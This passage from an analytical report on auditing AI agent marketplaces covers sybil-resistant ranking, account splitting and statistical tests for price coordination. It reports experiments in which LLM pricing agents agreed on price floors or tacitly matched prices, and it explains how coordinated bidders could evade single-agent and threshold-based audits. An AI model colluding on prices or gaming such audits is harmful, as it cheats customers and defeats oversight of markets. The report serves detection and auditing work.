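Agents can also use loops to gain reputation. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking called AgentRank-UC, which combines how often other agents use an agent with how well it performs. The usage score works like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, so a call from a highly ranked agent counts for more. The competence score works the same way, but gives more weight to calls that went well. If *x* is an agent's usage score and *y* is its competence score, its rank is proportional to *x*^*p* × *y*^(1 − *p*), where *p* sets the balance between them.

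They tested the ranking in a simulated market where a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents preferred to call each other. The table shows the clique's final share of the total ranking score across three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share | True competence of the top ten agents outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
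| Competence only | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |

AgentRank-UC reduced the clique's gain, but ignoring usage reduced it further. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that usage is still worth including when performance data are sparse or noisy. Their mathematical guarantee is quite weak. If a clique's competence score stays the same, calls among its members cannot give it the entire ranking, but they could still give it a large share.

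That proviso matters because the competence score comes from the callers' own reports. In the simulation, the clique inflated its number of calls, but the outcomes of those calls still reflected its true ability. Real siblings could report that every job they did for each other was perfect, much as the 80 wallets with one operator on Base gave ten agents scores of 100. The proposal includes random audits of 1–5% of the relationships between agents. It also lets agents confirm how many calls they received, but siblings would confirm each other's inflated counts.

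If the marketplace knows who owns each agent, it can remove calls between siblings before calculating the ranking, just as it cancels their sales of computing time before applying the cap. Marlow's agents could then no longer rise in the ranking by hiring each other.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain from splitting

Some rules make it unnecessary to know who owns which accounts. If the marketplace charges a 2% fee on every sale, Marlow pays the same whether it makes the sales through one account or four. But if each account's first 100 credits of sales are exempt, Marlow can get four exemptions by using four accounts. Splitting gains an owner nothing when two accounts together pay at least as much as one account would for the same total activity. The marketplace could therefore replace its cap on computing time with a single price per hour, although the richest owners might then buy most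 of the hours.

Such a rule is harder to design when buyers' requests affect prices. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies BRACE, a system for exchanging bundles of goods that sets prices based on what every identity says it wants. In a large market where each owner has one identity, an owner gains almost nothing by lying about what it wants, because it has so little effect on prices. But an owner that has good A and would also like good B can split its account in two and have one identity request A and the other request B, which increases the reported demand for B.

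Under Nag's assumptions, the resulting change in prices is at most proportional to the share of identities involved. The protection therefore extends to owners if every owner's share of the identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. But if one owner keeps a fixed share, such as 10%, and has a profitable way to shift prices, its gain does not disappear. Treating identities fairly also does not ensure fairness between owners, because an owner with four identities may receive four fair shares.

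The marketplace can also make identities expensive enough that splitting does not pay. Nag's condition is that in a market with *n* identities, the cost of maintaining *k* of them must be at least

*k* × *K* × *n*^(−1/2 + ε) + *G* × *k*/*n*

where ε is a small positive number and *K* and *G* are constants that depend on the market. The first part covers what each identity could gain by lying, and the second covers what the owner could gain by moving prices. If *K* is 10, *G* is 100 and ε is small enough to ignore, each identity must cost at least 2 credits in a market of 100 identities, but only 0.11 credits in a market of 10,000.

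An operator would have to estimate those constants, which Nag does not do for any real market. The result also assumes that demand responds smoothly to prices and that only one set of prices balances the market. When these assumptions fail, a few extra identities might move prices a lot. Even when they hold, the result offers little protection in a small market such as the publisher's tender, where Marlow controls two of the three bidders.

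## Testing for coordinated prices

If Marlow has promised the publisher independent bids from C and D, an auditor can't conclude from high prices alone that Marlow broke that promise, because agents with different owners often keep prices high too.

### High prices without a shared owner

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

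Matching prices alone are weak evidence of coordination. In the textbook version of this game, competing sellers of identical goods with equal costs also end up at identical prices, because each undercuts the others until the price reaches cost. The auditor therefore needs to know how far the matched price is above the competitive one.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, each using one of the cheapest models from four providers. The sellers saw the last 20 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but Lee did not tell them how demand worked or mention coordination. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and scored profits from 0 (competitive) to 1 (a perfect cartel).

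| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Runs with near-cartel profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 19 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 3 |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted above what a cartel would have charged, so high that buyers left and the sellers' profits looked competitive. An auditor who looked only at profits would have missed the high prices. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets, so using different models was not a reliable protection. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as providers replace them.

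Some sellers tolerated losing business to a rival. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and the lower price gave DeepSeek clearly higher profits. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Every seller in the experiment was working for itself, so an auditor who took this lasting sacrifice as a sign of a common owner would have been wrong.

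Agents do not always coordinate prices when they cannot communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade metal with a competitive price of $90. Sellers that could message each other kept asking for more than $90, while those that could not had stopped after ten rounds. These were older models in a different kind of market, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's. Prices also depended on instructions. The average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26 when the sellers received a message from their "CEO" threatening to decommission those with thin margins. It was still $96.16 when they were also warned that a regulator was reading their messages.

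### One owner or two

A simple model shows how sharing an owner can affect two agents' pricing. Suppose agent C sells 100 − 2*p*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>D</sub> translations a day, where *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> are the prices charged by C and D, and D's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Each translation costs 10 credits to produce. If C raises its price by 1 credit, it sells two fewer translations a day and D sells one more.

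C's profit is (*p*<sub>C</sub> − 10)(100 − 2*p*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>D</sub>), which is highest when *p*<sub>C</sub> = (120 + *p*<sub>D</sub>)/4. If C and D have separate owners and both follow this rule, they each charge 40. An owner of both also counts the customers who move from one agent to the other, so it has each agent charge 55.

| | C's price | D's price | C's profit | D's profit | Total |
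|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| One owner | 55 | 55 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 4,050 |
| C undercuts D | 43.75 | 55 | 2,278 | 1,519 | 3,797 |

With D's price at 55, C could earn 253 more credits by cutting its own price to 43.75. Those 253 credits are C's regret, the extra profit an agent could have earned by changing its own choices in a consistent way. Marlow has no reason to let C make this cut, because D would lose 506 credits. Two separate owners might also keep their prices at 55 if each expected the other to retaliate against a cut, and C's regret would still be 253.

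### Comparing the price with a competitive benchmark

The simplest test compares the actual price with a benchmark, the price that separate owners would charge. In this example, the actual price is 55 and the benchmark is 40. The auditor can calculate the benchmark from costs and demand, or take it from similar markets where C and D do not both sell. The calculation uses the kinds of data that *Detecting Cartels* lists for economic tests of collusion, including prices, quantities, market shares and factors that shift cost or demand.

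The test's main weakness is that it relies on reported costs. If a translation really cost 32.50 credits, separate owners would charge exactly 55. Marlow can also raise the reported cost to that level, for example by having C and D buy translation software from another sibling at an inflated price. The auditor should therefore check what siblings charge each other before relying on the costs in their books.

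Comparing prices with those in similar markets avoids some of these problems, but it can also mislead. If the sellers in those markets are like Lee's Claude agents, their prices are already near the cartel level, and C and D's prices will look normal. If the comparison does reveal a gap, it shows that competition is weak, which can happen whether the sellers have one owner or several.

### Do the bids move together?

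A second approach ignores the level of prices and looks at how bids vary. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out what competitive bids must look like when each firm knows its own costs but not its rivals'. Two of their conditions are useful here:

- **Conditional independence.** Once the auditor has allowed for everything the bidders publicly know about costs, one firm's bid should not help predict another's.
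- **Exchangeability.** Only costs should affect bids. If two firms swapped costs, their bids should swap too, and a firm should bid just as hard against one rival as against another with the same costs.

Cartels often break the first condition with fake bids and the second by going easy on each other.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They divided each of the 450 bids in 138 auctions by an engineer's estimate of the job's cost, then predicted this ratio from the firm's distance to the site, how busy it was, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distance and spare capacity. The residual is the part of each bid that these factors don't explain. The residual correlation between two firms measures how closely their bids move together after accounting for costs.

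For a correlation *r* over *n* shared auctions, the test statistic is

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] × √(*n* − 3)

and a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Firms 2 and 4 bid against each other 67 times with a residual correlation of −0.52, so *z* was −4.66. When one bid low, the other tended to bid high, as they would if they took turns submitting fake bids.

Of the 23 pairs with enough shared auctions, four failed the independence test. One other pair, firms 2 and 5, failed the exchangeability test. At a 5% threshold, about one of 23 innocent pairs would fail each test by chance. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the failures because those firms rarely bid in the same auctions, which left two pairs, firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5. The owners of firms 2 and 5 had both received penalties for rigging bids together in the 1980s.

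Even so, Bajari and Ye did not conclude that either pair the tests had flagged for a closer look was colluding. They asked two industry veterans what profit margins were realistic, then calculated the margins that collusion would imply. These were far higher than the veterans thought plausible, and the estimated probability that the firms were competing was close to 1.

To run the tests on agents, the auditor needs data from many auctions, including the losing bids, and good measures of each bidder's costs. Leaving out a factor that affects costs can produce false alarms. Bajari and Ye's first version left out local experience and flagged many more firms than the version that included it, which they added after contractors explained how much knowing a state's regulations mattered. For AI agents, the missing factor may be the model they run on. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents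 running on the same model independently gave a piece of their work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two unrelated translation agents built on one model could misjudge the same manuscript in the same way, and their bids would move together without any coordination.

The opposite problem can arise when agents' costs hardly vary. Bajari and Ye prove that if nothing observable shifts costs, a cartel of some bidders can produce the same data as competition. Road crews' costs differ with their distance from each job, but agents that rent the same computing power at the same published price may have no such difference. The auditor could look for an event that changes one agent's costs but not its rivals', such as a price rise by a model provider that only that agent uses.

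A careful cartel can also pass Bajari and Ye's tests. If every bidder multiplies its competitive bid by 1.1, the bids still satisfy all the conditions, although the customer pays 10% more. Some schemes don't change the agents' bids at all, so detecting them requires different tests.

### Regret audits

A pricing agent leaves better records than a road builder. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose using them to calculate regret. Their audit looks at one seller at a time and never needs the other sellers' data. If *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*) is the profit the seller would have made at price *p* in round *t*, its regret over *T* rounds is

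max<sub>σ</sub> (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> [*u*<sub>t</sub>(σ(*p*<sub>t</sub>)) − *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*<sub>t</sub>)]

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the price it charged and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 55, charge 43.75". A seller that is responding well to its market has a regret close to zero, whatever the others do.

The replacement rule matters because colluding sellers can easily pass a simpler audit that checks only whether one fixed price would have earned more. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, two sellers collude at 0.66. The first can recognise customers with little to spend, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn this seller more than that mixture, so it passes the simpler audit. But it would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 every time, which the full audit detects.

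Prices can move together without collusion. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because each can see that demand is higher. Hartline and colleagues argue that no sensible definition of collusion could include this, and their test allows it.

For each round, the auditor needs to know the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the agent chose that price. The probabilities help the auditor estimate how much the agent would have sold at other prices. If C charges 43.75 in a random 1% of rounds, the auditor counts each sale in those rounds 100 times, to stand in for the rounds in which C charged something else. The original version of the test requires an agent to try every possible price now and then.

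Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop that requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. For a price the agent never tried, the auditor assumes the agent would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it tried, or the maximum possible if it tried no lower price. This gives the highest regret consistent with the records, and the seller passes if even that is low. The burden of proof is therefore on the seller. An agent that never changes its price will usually fail, even if it is not colluding, and many of the agents in Lee's experiment stopped changing their prices after the first 30 rounds.

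The guarantee also takes a great deal of data. With *k* possible prices up to a maximum of *P*, a regret threshold *r*, an error rate α, and a probability of at least π for every price the agent uses, the audit is reliable after

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds. For ten prices up to 1 credit, a threshold of 0.05, a 5% error rate and a minimum probability of 2%, that is about 1.7 billion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues themselves think the method suits markets with very frequent sales. It would be no help with a handful of translation tenders.

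The audit's result also depends on the seller's cost, as the benchmark test's does. Because the auditor may not know that cost, the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. C's regret at 55 is 253 if its cost is 10, but 78 if its cost is 20 and zero if its cost is 32.50. Hartline and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where learning algorithms settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, that seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the plausible range went up to 0.3. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and note that regulators could require pricing software to record the cost it was given. A marketplace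 could require the same of its sellers.

Incompetent pricing also produces regret. Lee's GPT agents would probably fail the audit, since their prices drifted above even the cartel level. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a regulator could reasonably insist on one. But an auditor who wants to know whether Marlow coordinated C and D has to tell coordination from incompetence, and it helps to check who gained from the mistake. When C stays at 55 instead of undercutting, D keeps 506 credits it would otherwise have lost. A merely incompetent agent would give up profit whether or not a sibling benefited.

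Even without an algorithm's records, auditors can find signs of missed profit in bids. *Missing Bids* documents that in sealed-bid public procurement in Japan, very few losing bids were just above the winning one. If no rival is close behind, the winner could have bid slightly more with little risk of losing. A competing firm should notice that and raise its bids. The gap makes more sense if the losers knew roughly what the winner would bid and deliberately bid well above it, as D does when it bids absurdly high to make C look reasonable.

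### When sellers share pricing software

Sellers with different owners may all buy their pricing software from the same company. American plaintiffs have sued RealPage, which sells such software to landlords, and a supplier of similar software to hotels, alleging that the customers agreed to let the software raise all their prices. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing* (Harrington, 2024) offers a way to tell whether customers agreed to adopt the software's pricing or each chose it independently. A defendant in litigation over hotel pricing hired Harrington after the research had begun, but nobody funded the study.

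The test depends on whether customers adopt the developer's pricing software together or separately. If they have agreed to adopt it together, the developer does best by maximising their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. If each customer decides alone, it will pay only for the extra profit the software brings it. Raising everyone's prices does not increase that extra profit, because a seller that refuses the software also benefits when its rivals charge more. The developer therefore has to offer something else, such as prices that follow demand more closely.

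Harrington's model has many sellers, and each one's demand depends on its own price and the average of the others'. With the numbers from the C-and-D example, the average prices are:

| Share of sellers using the software | Independent choices: all sellers | Agreement: users | Agreement: non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 42.18 | 40.17 |
| 50% | 40 | 45.12 | 40.73 |
| 75% | 40 | 49.18 | 41.84 |
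| 100% | 40 | 55 | – |

Under an agreement, prices rise as more sellers join, and sellers who use the software charge more than those who don't. Without an agreement, the average price stays at 40 for everyone. The software reacts equally strongly to demand in both cases, so sharp price rises at busy times are not evidence of an agreement.

To apply the test, the auditor needs to know who uses the software, when they started, and what average prices were in periods or markets with different shares of users. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* suggests that competition authorities could also use the test as a screen, a statistical test that picks out cases for investigation without proving wrongdoing. The paper cites German petrol stations as a market that fits the pattern. Harrington reports that, in this research by Assad and colleagues, margins rose where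 two or three stations competed only if all of them adopted the software, and stations with no local rival gained nothing. In American apartment rentals, Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence that buildings with the software cut rents further in slumps than others did, but also that wider use of it could raise rents for everyone.

A positive result does not prove that the customers agreed to anything. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, warns that a developer may have reason to recommend high prices without its customers' support or knowledge. Adoption may also spread fastest where demand is already growing, which would make prices and adoption rise together even without coordination.

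The table is still useful for siblings, even though there is no agreement to prove. An owner that sets prices for a quarter of the sellers in a market has the same incentives as a cartel of that size. If Marlow keeps adding translation agents under new names and they price together, the auditor should see their prices rise as Marlow's share grows.

### Comparing siblings with strangers

None of these tests isolates the effect of a shared owner. A test based on Bajari and Ye's exchangeability condition might, by checking whether C treats D differently from an unrelated rival in the same position. The reasoning below is an inference from the pricing model for C and D, not an established test.

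A self-interested C charges (120 + *p*)/4 when a stranger charges *p*. If Marlow wants to maximise the total for C and D, C charges (110 + 2*p*)/4 when D charges *p*.

| Rival's price | C's price against a stranger | C's price against its sibling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 47.50 | 7.50 |
| 45 | 41.25 | 50 | 8.75 |
| 55 | 43.75 | 55 | 11.25 |

C charges more when it competes against D, whatever price D sets, and it follows D's price changes twice as closely. The difference is always a quarter of D's profit per sale, because Marlow loses that profit when C takes a customer from D. C's own cost does not affect the difference, so if Marlow exaggerates that cost, both of C's prices rise by the same amount and the gap stays the same. Comparing the two prices therefore avoids the main weakness of the benchmark and regret tests.

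The auditor needs to compare cases where C faces only D with similar cases where it faces only a stranger. Customers must see the two rivals as equally good substitutes for C. If D specialises in medical texts and the stranger competes with C for legal ones, C has an innocent reason to treat them differently. Real markets may not supply enough matched cases, so rerunning C with the rival's identity changed could be easier, if the owner allows access.

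If C behaves like Lee's more collusive models, it may compete weakly against everyone, and auditors will learn nothing about its owner from the comparison. Marlow could also arrange this deliberately by making C compete as weakly with strangers as it does with D. In a market with one stranger, C's profit would then fall from 1,800 to about 1,736 a day once the stranger had adjusted its own price. Coordinating C and D earns Marlow an extra 450 a day, so it could do this in six such markets and still make more than it would without coordination.

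## When each agent's bids look competitive

The benchmark test and the regret audit both examine one agent at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for bidders to take money from a seller that such tests would miss. Each agent bids any particular amount as often as it would if it were competing, but the agents' bids rise and fall together.

### Why the seller loses

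Suppose two bidders compete for an item, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. Each bid is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The seller's expected revenue depends on how the two bids are related:

| Relation between the bids | Expected highest bid |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2/3 |
| Always identical | 1/2 |
| Always opposite (one bids *x*, the other 1 − *x*) | 3/4 |

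If two bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that both are below *x* is *x*², so the highest bid averages 2/3. If the bids are always identical, the highest bid averages 1/2, the same as a single bid. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, yet each bidder's own record looks the same as before. In the publisher's tender the lowest price wins, so identical bids would raise the expected price from 1/3 to 1/2.

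Opposite bids help the seller when each agent's own record looks competitive. Cartels often take turns winning, but this is profitable when the designated loser bids worse than it would in competition, which changes the loser's own record. Bajari and Ye's firms 2 and 4 looked suspicious because one tended to bid high when the other bid low. In the scheme Xu and colleagues describe, the warning sign is bids that move in the same direction.

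Bids that move together can hurt the seller without benefiting the bidders, who may lose more often to outsiders. In one simulation with two such bidders and two outsiders, the pair's chance of winning fell from 50% to 48.7%, but its profit still rose. The colluders' profit rose in every case Xu and colleagues tried where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably. But against an outsider that always bid 0.9, identical bidding nearly halved the pair's profit.

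### Why a longer record of one agent doesn't help

Like Bajari and Ye, Xu and colleagues examine residuals, which are what remains of each bid after accounting for factors that affect every bidder in that round, the bidder's usual bid level, and its response to public market conditions. In the scheme, each bidder's residuals have the same distribution as under competition, but the colluders' residuals are correlated.

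The data from a single agent's history therefore has the same statistical properties whether or not the agent is colluding. If a test based only on that history flags 5% of innocent agents, it also flags 5% of colluding ones, no matter how many bids it includes. Xu and colleagues checked this in simulated markets with eight bidders, two of them colluding. The single-agent tests' detection rate stayed at about 5% no matter how strong the correlation was. A test that compared pairs of agents detected strong coordination every time.

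The result holds only if the shared influence on the bids changes independently from one auction to the next. If C and D both bid high for a week and then low for a week, each agent's own record contains suspicious runs. In a simulation with a moderately persistent influence, the correlation between a bidder's successive residuals was 0.40, which an auditor could detect without looking at other bidders' records.

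Regret audits may fail too, for a different reason. Honest bidders whose bids vary unpredictably have some regret, and in the simulations they had more than the colluders did. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the colluders. Xu and colleagues have not proved this in general, and the argument assumes that the unexplained variation is noise rather than a good response to something the auditor can't see.

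The auditor still has useful tests despite the theorem. If Marlow raises C's and D's prices from 40 to 55, each agent's own prices change, so the benchmark test works as well as before. The theorem also doesn't cover tests that compare two bidders, such as Bajari and Ye's independence test. Those tests can give false alarms, though, because bids can be correlated for innocent reasons.

### Two agents on one model

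Marlow could make its agents' bids move together on purpose, but bids from agents with different owners might also move together by default if the agents run on the same base model.

To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues ran 20 language models from 19 developers under three sets of instructions each, which made 60 agents. The agents bid on 200 made-up orders at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each order had six features, such as its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. The table shows the average residual correlation at a temperature of 0.3, depending on how much the auditor allows for.

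| What the auditor allows for | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with curved effects and interactions, tested on orders not used for fitting | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

The correlations shrink as the auditor accounts for more of the factors that affect bids. For example, agents that all bid more for urgent orders seem coordinated to an auditor who ignores urgency. Under the strictest analysis, agents on different models show no average correlation, while the average for agents on the same model has a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.078. The effect varies by developer, with averages from −0.05 to 0.17.

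A correlation of 0.053 is small. With the test statistic Bajari and Ye used, it would become significant for a single pair only after about 1,370 shared auctions. It would also cost the seller little. If two bidders' residuals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, and their average bids are equal, the highest bid exceeds that average by

σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

in expectation. A correlation of 0.053 reduces this gain by less than 3%, whereas a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 68%. Sharing a base model therefore seems a minor problem for sellers on this evidence, unless an owner deliberately strengthens the effect.

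The correlation fell as the temperature rose, from 0.070 at a temperature of 0 to 0.009 at 0.6 and roughly zero at 1.0 and above. The decline is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.002), although the correlation itself was clearly above zero only at a temperature of 0.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature, but that would not work for every model. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 5 that set a non-default temperature return an error. Many of the models in the experiment were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may behave differently.

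### Do different models really bid independently?

Evidence from simulated trading suggests that strong models may behave alike even when they come from different developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. It measured how closely each pair's decisions moved together after allowing for the gap between an asset's price and its fair value. More capable pairs had higher correlations, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If bidding works the same way, bids from two honest owners who each choose a top model could look coordinated.

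However, Ross and colleagues controlled only for the price gap, while their scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Models that respond sensibly to these other factors will have correlated residuals, much as Xu and colleagues' agents did when the auditor ignored four of the six features. Stronger models may simply be better at noticing the same relevant facts. The study also covers only 21 pairs of models. It supports controlling for everything the agents could see, but is weak evidence that strong models would still bid alike once auditors did so.

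Forecasting studies find much higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events with known outcomes, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that forecasts have a right answer that all competent models approach, while bids do not. The error measure probably also contributes, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every model's error in the same direction even if the models reasoned independently. An auditor should not use these figures as a baseline for bids.

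### When honest bidders are already correlated

Xu and colleagues also studied a real auction. Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its blockchain about every 12 seconds. Specialist businesses called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs chosen, and the payment goes to whoever proposes the next block. The bids are public and each builder has a lasting identity. The data cover 24 days, 5,408 auctions, 39 bidders and 77,684 bids. Public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained.

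Many builders' residuals were strongly correlated, and more data didn't change that. If honest builders' residuals were independent, an auditor could detect weaker coordination by collecting more bids, because the smallest detectable correlation would shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of shared auctions. Xu and colleagues took the 55 pairs that had bid in at least 3,000 of the same auctions and recalculated their correlations using fewer rounds. They also shuffled the bids to see how large the correlations would be by chance. The table shows the correlation that 5% of pairs exceeded.

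| Rounds used | Real bids | Shuffled bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

With 3,000 rounds, an auditor can be nearly certain that a correlation of 0.3 is not due to chance. But a correlation of that size would not be unusual in a market where many honest pairs have higher ones. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the auditor has to set the threshold at a level that only 5% of honest pairs exceed. With more data, the auditor can measure each pair's correlation more precisely, but honest pairs will still be correlated.

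Many of the most correlated pairs were identities with the same operator, which is lawful and common on Ethereum. After Xu and colleagues removed the same-operator pairs they could identify, the threshold was still 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at almost the same time, and so might share infrastructure, lowered it to 0.50. If some of those pairs were competitors, 0.50 is too low.

The paper's main comparison puts these thresholds at 20 to 32 times what chance alone would require, but it assumes 20,000 shared rounds, far more than the 5,408 auctions in the data. Xu and colleagues estimated a chance threshold of 0.088 by shuffling the actual bids. The thresholds are about 6 to 9 times that value, which is still far too high for a screen to catch weak coordination.

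Honest builders have good reason to bid alike. Pahari and Canidio (2025) explain in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* that builders with access to the same transaction should each raise their bids by the fee it pays. Some private services send transactions to several builders but not all. Those builders would raise their bids together, and adjusting for factors that affect every bidder would not remove the correlation. But shared transactions may explain only part of it, because in Pahari and Canidio's eight minutes of data, transactions available to only one builder paid 77% to 84% of the fees in winning blocks.

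A coalition could hide below such a high threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that two coordinating builders could take about 0.5% to 0.9% of the proposers' revenue without exceeding it, and five builders about 4.6% to 10.6%. The lower figure in each range applies if the auditor also screens for simultaneous bids. Builders could get past that screen by bidding simultaneously to look like one operator's lawful group, but then they could no longer claim to be independent competitors.

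### Counting owners instead of looking for collusion

The bids that most resembled the scheme came from five pairs of identities with correlations of up to 0.992. Each pair belonged to a single operator, and its two identities hardly ever outbid each other for the lead. Xu and colleagues know of no statistical test that separates such lawful groups from conspiracies, so they propose measuring how many independent decision-makers a market contains.

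Residual correlation can help auditors link identities that have no ownership records. Xu and colleagues tested it on one day of data covering 48 builders, including 24 pairs known to share an operator. If an auditor picked one of these pairs and one other pair at random, the same-operator pair would have the higher correlation 95.1% of the time. At a threshold of 0.80, the test caught 23 of the 24 pairs and flagged 5.4% of the other pairs.

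Those 24 pairs came from only six operators, so their results are not independent. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the 95.1% figure is 75.4% to 99.3%. At the reported rates, an auditor who checked 1,000 pairs that included 24 sibling pairs would find 23 of the sibling pairs and flag about 53 others. Some of the 53 might be siblings nobody had identified, so the auditor would need to check them all against funding trails or registration records.

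In the bidding experiment, agents that shared a model had correlations far below 0.80, but they had different instructions. Two strangers who bought the same bidding agent and kept its default settings might well have a correlation above 0.80, so the auditor should check for that before inferring a common owner.

A market can look much less competitive when agents with the same owner are counted as one competitor. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each competitor's market share. If C, D and an unrelated translator each win a third of the publisher's tenders, the index is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. Counting C and D as one competitor raises it to (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration. Combining C and D reduces that number from 3 to 1.8.

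Xu and colleagues calculated the index for a single day on Ethereum, using each builder's share of the leading bids:

| How they grouped the bidders | Competitors | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By identity | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bids | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Grouping by operator raised measured concentration by 247.5%, and adding groups based on similar bids brought the rise to 324.5%, so most of the increase came from ownership labels. Grouping by similar bids alone raised concentration by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. At one threshold, this method split one operator's five identities and merged two operators labeled as separate. Bids are therefore better for extending ownership labels than for replacing them.

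### How far this carries over to agents

The argument combines two findings that Xu and colleagues never observed together. The language-model experiment shows that sharing a model can make bids move together, and the Ethereum data show that honest bidders' bids can be too correlated for a screen to work. But the paper acknowledges that the Ethereum block builders do not run language models.

An agent marketplace might be easier to audit than Ethereum. In the experiment, agents on different models had an average correlation of almost exactly zero. If nearly all honest pairs were close to that average, the auditor could use a low threshold, and more data would help after all. But the threshold depends on the most correlated honest pairs, and some pairs could be highly correlated even if the average is near zero. A marketplace would have to measure how widely the correlations vary, using agents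 whose owners it has verified as separate.

Better ownership records might have lowered the Ethereum threshold too. The labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders in the one-day data, so some pairs that Xu and colleagues counted as honest may have shared an owner. One of their two label sources identified builders only through blocks they had won, so it could not label a builder that never won. The ownership results come from a single day because the labels in the 24-day data covered only 9 of 39 builders, leaving 7 known same-owner pairs from two operators.

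Even with perfect records, it is sometimes hard to count the separate competitors in a market. Pahari and Canidio describe BuilderNet as a joint project of two builders, Flashbots and Beaverbuild, while Beaverbuild also ran its own builder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, found that BuilderNet had absorbed Beaverbuild's market share by December 2025, and that the market remained as concentrated as before. Someone counting names might have taken BuilderNet for a new competitor.

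Counting owners also doesn't establish misconduct. It doesn't show whether Marlow coordinated C's and D's bids or claimed they were independent, and it may understate how independent the bids are if the two agents run separately.

Separate owners, in turn, do not guarantee independent judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measure the effect with a formula. If *N* agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

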